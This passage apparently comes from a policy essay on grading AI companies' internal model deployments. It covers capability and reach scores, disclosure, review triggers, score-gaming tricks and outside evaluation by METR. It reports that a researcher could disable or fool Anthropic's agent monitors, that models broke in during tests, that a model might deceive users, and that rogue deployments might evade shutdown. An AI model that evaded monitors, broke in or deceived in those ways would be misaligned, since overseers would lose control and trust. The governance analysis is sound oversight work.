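The four criteria describe how a company uses a model, not how capable it is. The staff assistant's 3,000 users are a minor concern if it runs on a model weaker than the ones customers already have, but a serious one if it runs on an unreleased model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The chat trial's zeros would also be misleading if the trial used such a model.

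An illustrative fifth scale could score a model 0 if it is no stronger than the company's best public model, 1 if it is somewhat stronger, 2 if it is much stronger in a dangerous field such as hacking, and 3 if it crosses a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy. The top level should apply whether or not the model is public. Otherwise a dangerous public model would score 0 even if it were rewriting the company's training code.

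It makes more sense to use the capability score first, to decide which deployments need a full profile, and then use the other four scores to describe the arrangement. If all five were added together, the chat trial with the most dangerous possible model would total 3, half as much as the coding agents with a harmless one. Delaney and colleagues similarly suggest that developers focus risk reports on their highest-risk internal systems, which they identify partly by whether a system has fewer safety features, as a helpful-only model does.

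METR's October review of Anthropic supports giving capability this priority. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited abilities rather than to its safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the same users and permissions could become unsafe when a company switches to a stronger model.

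Capability is also the hardest of the five to score. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report results on a few public tests of research and coding skill, but they acknowledge that the best models may soon score too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. They also point out that a model can perform far better when it has more computing power to work on an answer. The level therefore depends partly on how much computing power the company allows, and staff may give the model more than the testers did. METR's evaluators have the same difficulty scoring public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

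Even good access leaves wide uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The pace of improvement is not the same as the level of ability, but the width of that range suggests that a capability scale can't usefully be much finer than four levels.

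A single capability score can also hide a model's greater strength in one area. Anthropic's Model 2 is only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall but well ahead on the test of replacing the company's researchers. It would get a 1 for general ability but might get a 2 for the dangerous field where it is strongest. The second score is more useful for a model that staff use heavily for engineering.

### Which facts to disclose first

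A company can't grade itself credibly without publishing something, and some facts cost it more to publish than others. Charnock and colleagues list fifteen questions for developers to answer about their internal models and pick four to answer first:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
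3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

They chose these because the benefit is large and the burden and risk to companies are small. They argue largely that developers already have to do similar things, or have started to. For example, signatories of the EU Code of Practice must already report serious incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that cover some unusually capable internal models. This is a sensible way to get a first round of disclosure, but the order reflects what companies can easily disclose as well as what outsiders most need.

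The four questions cover capability and one part of autonomy, but not headcount, reach or duration. The longer list does include questions about who has access and which uses the company prohibits. Two of the four concern safeguards, which the example's scores leave out. A company could report safeguards next to the profile, but it shouldn't be able to subtract points for them, because a promised monitor is harder to check than a number of users.

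In the example, the question about review distinguishes the two deployments well on its own, because no expert reviews the training agents' changes, while a person reviews all of the coding agents' changes. But a company that ran both might report a single percentage. If the coding agents made 2,000 reviewed changes to the training pipeline in a month and the training agents made 40 unreviewed ones, the company could truthfully say that it had reviewed 98% of the changes. The figure is useful for grading only if the company breaks it down by deployment.

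Charnock and colleagues gave lower priority to duration, the number of internal deployments active at once, and how long the models' tasks would take. The example supports this choice for duration. Without the duration scores, the training agents total 6, the coding agents 5 and the staff assistant 3, so the tie disappears. Duration had contributed half of the staff assistant's total, even though a chatbot without tools doesn't become much more dangerous after four months.

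The number of deployments is an even weaker measure, because the company decides what counts as one deployment. The same 3,000 people using the same assistant could count as one deployment or as 60, one for each department.

Duration is still worth recording, because a date is easy to check and a model that has been around longer has had more time to spread. It works better as a way to schedule reviews than as a score.

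### When to grade again

Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changes significantly. They leave the definition of a significant change to future work. A fixed schedule is simpler to enforce, while a report after each significant change is more informative but relies on the company to notice the change.

Delaney and colleagues offer a more specific trigger, that the previous safety case no longer holds. They break the risk into three factors, which METR also uses. Means are the harmful actions a model or person could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. The developer should submit an updated safety case if any of the three has increased since the last report, or if there has been a significant unforeseen incident. If the change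 has significantly invalidated the old case, the developer has 14 days to provide a comprehensive update.

Suppose a company starts a chat trial on 1 March and files a report that day, arguing that the model is safe because it has no tools. On 11 March the researchers connect it to the training code. If the company reports every 90 days, outsiders learn about this on 30 May, 80 days after the change. Under the trigger proposed by Delaney and colleagues, the company's argument no longer holds once the model is connected, and the company must provide a new one by 25 March.

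The weakness is that the company writes the safety case. If the March report had argued only that "monitoring will catch any serious misbehaviour", the company could claim that connecting the tools changed nothing. A profile could prevent this by having the company state that its argument holds for reach 0 and autonomy 0. If either score rose, the argument would no longer apply, and nobody would have to judge whether the change was significant.

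Profiles would not replace the broader trigger, because the scores don't measure motive. For example, a model could start deceiving its users while its permissions stayed the same. Delaney and colleagues do include motive in their table of indicators, which covers all three risk factors for both misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders. In their account, harm requires all three factors together, which is a reason to multiply scores instead of adding them. They intend the insider indicators mainly for confidential reports to regulators, which is sensible because a public list of weak points in staff screening would help a malicious applicant get hired.

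Triggers based on change can also go off too often. Means increase almost every time a company trains a better model, and a team may connect new tools every week. Charnock and colleagues warn that frequent reports could encourage companies to rush them or to report changes improperly. Delaney and colleagues would scale the depth of a report to the size of the advance since the previous report, so a small improvement might need a page and a large one might need a full safety case.

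It is probably best to use all three triggers. A changed score would require a short update within days, a broken safety case would require a full one within 14 days, and the 90-day report would catch gradual changes that never crossed into a new level. Charnock and colleagues would also have companies report any new kind of privileged task, even when they believe the old safety case covers it.

A scheme also needs a rule for lowering a grade. If scores could only rise, a company would get no credit for restricting a model, as OpenAI did with Astra. But if scores could fall immediately, a company could disconnect a model's tools the day before a report and reconnect them the day after. Reporting the highest score in the period alongside the current one would avoid both problems.

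### Gaming the scores

The simplest way to lower a user score is to split users into separate deployments. The staff assistant's 3,000 users score 3 together, but if the company divided them into 150 groups of 20 and called each group a separate deployment, each would score 0. The rule should therefore count everyone in the company who can use any version of the model.

Renaming a model lowers its duration score. A company that gave its assistant a new version number every two weeks would never score above 0. One answer is for a renamed or retrained version to inherit the age of the model it came from, with the count restarting only after a new pretraining run. Charnock and colleagues ask developers how their internal models relate to their public ones, and the same information for every internal version would show which model each one came from. They also expect most of the work of disclosure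 to come at the start, when a company has to build an inventory of its internally deployed models. The company would need that inventory to apply the inheritance rule.

These tricks work especially well when the grade is a sum of the scores. Suppose a law banned any deployment with a total above 5. The company could make the staff assistant legal by renaming the model, which would cut its total from 6 to 3. It could make the training agents legal by stopping each run after 23 hours, which would lower their autonomy score from 3 to 2, though they would still change training code without approval. If the law limited only reach, the company could not comply by lowering other scores.

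Splitting the work between agents is harder to detect. One agent could plan for days without permission to change anything, while another changes shared systems in runs of a few minutes. If they are scored separately, neither gets a 3 on both reach and autonomy, though together they do what the training agents do. The score should therefore apply to all the agents working on a task.

Publishing grades could also have bad effects even if no company cheats. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers might treat a standard as the most they need to do, and might justify weak practices by pointing to competitors whose practices are weaker. A company with a reach score of 2 could defend it indefinitely because all its rivals had a 3. Charnock and colleagues also note that pressure to publish might discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely. Regulators therefore have reason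 to attach duties to particular levels rather than rely on embarrassment to bring the scores down.

### What the records can confirm

Most of the scores correspond to records that companies already keep or could keep cheaply.

| Score | Record | What could make it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Accounts and logins | Shared or stolen credentials |
| Reach | Permission settings and connected tools | Security flaws, or agents using other people's accounts |
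| Autonomy | Times of agent sessions and human messages | People who approve steps without reading them |
| Duration | A dated hash of each version | Use before the company registers the version |
| Capability | Test results and transcripts | Tests that are too easy, or too little computing power in the test |

An auditor also has to know that the records are complete, and a company may not know that itself. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company discovered the missing set in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

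The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is good evidence that the final count is right. But Anthropic had already published the wrong count in good faith, and it discovered the gap because it had to assemble its records for an outsider. A company grading its own deployments could easily leave out a forgotten cluster or a vendor's platform in the same way.

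Records can also be tampered with. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. The safest arrangement is to store the logs behind an access grade that prevents both the graded agents and the staff who run them from changing the logs.

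### METR's work inside the companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the closest thing so far to an outside check across the industry. METR got access to the companies' strongest internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. It wrote a private report for each company, then a public one. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its reports for a company's approval. This time the companies could decide which of their secrets appeared, but had no right to approve publication.

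The assessment covered each company as a whole, rather than a single model at release, and METR designed it to be repeated. This suits grading because a company's deployments change even when it releases nothing new. METR also found limits on the agents that a table of permissions could not have shown. It judged that they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

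However, the pilot had several features that would be serious flaws in a grading scheme. Any company could withdraw without outsiders knowing, up until it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, which publishing a grade for each company would do. METR openly says the reason is that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

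The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports went deeper into a single company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. From the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Finding this small mistake required someone outside the company to see more than the summary.

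In the October review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In a grading scheme, that would be a reason for an outsider to raise a score the company had given itself.

In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Two careful organisations with much the same data could therefore disagree about whether a company had crossed a threshold. Scores for reach or users should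 cause fewer disputes of this kind, because they depend on settings and accounts rather than on a judgment about what sped up research.

METR reached this view during its larger assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which took over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. The assessment took about 27 person-weeks, and repeating it every quarter at four companies would take around ten people working full time. Checking a profile should be quicker than estimating research speed, but it would have to happen more often.

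Publication delay is another problem. The May report described the companies as they were between mid-February and mid-March, and the November review covered models from nearly four months earlier. A profile published after a similar delay would probably be out of date.

### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator who works inside a company continuously could shorten the delay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like that of an employee. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and that the company gave them work computers and desks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is talking to others, including Hugging Face.

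Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬, but it can redact its secrets, as it did in the November assessment. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is missing.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's criteria for its evaluators' independence cover share ownership and financial or operational dependence on the company, but not friendships.

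The objection about friendships matters less for a grade than for the judgments METR has mostly made so far. An evaluator who likes the staff might be too generous in judging whether a model has bad intentions, but would find it harder to misjudge whether 200 or 2,000 people have accounts. The objection about authority applies in full, because an evaluator the company can send away can check only what the company allows. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority and METR doesn't, although Amodei has since proposed legislation that would cover embedded evaluators.

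Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is little point in verifying companies' safety claims while the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, outsiders should first produce much more evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can, so that companies can copy one another's methods, outside scientists can join the argument, and everyone can judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

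Numerical levels would partly answer Cotra's complaint because, unlike "we carefully limit internal access", they can be disproved. For example, "reach 2, no exceptions" is false if one agent can change training code without approval. Five numbers would also reveal few secrets, so a company would have less reason to redact them. But if an evaluator published only the numbers, outsiders would have to take its judgment on trust. It would also need to publish its method, including which systems it inspected, how it sampled the logs, and which requests the company refused.

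Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a written record can be used against them later. That argument is more convincing when a company expects someone to check its reports. A law could give companies a reason to allow checks by setting every unverified score to the maximum. A developer that sent its evaluators away, or refused them the logs for one cluster, would score 3 for reach until it restored their access.
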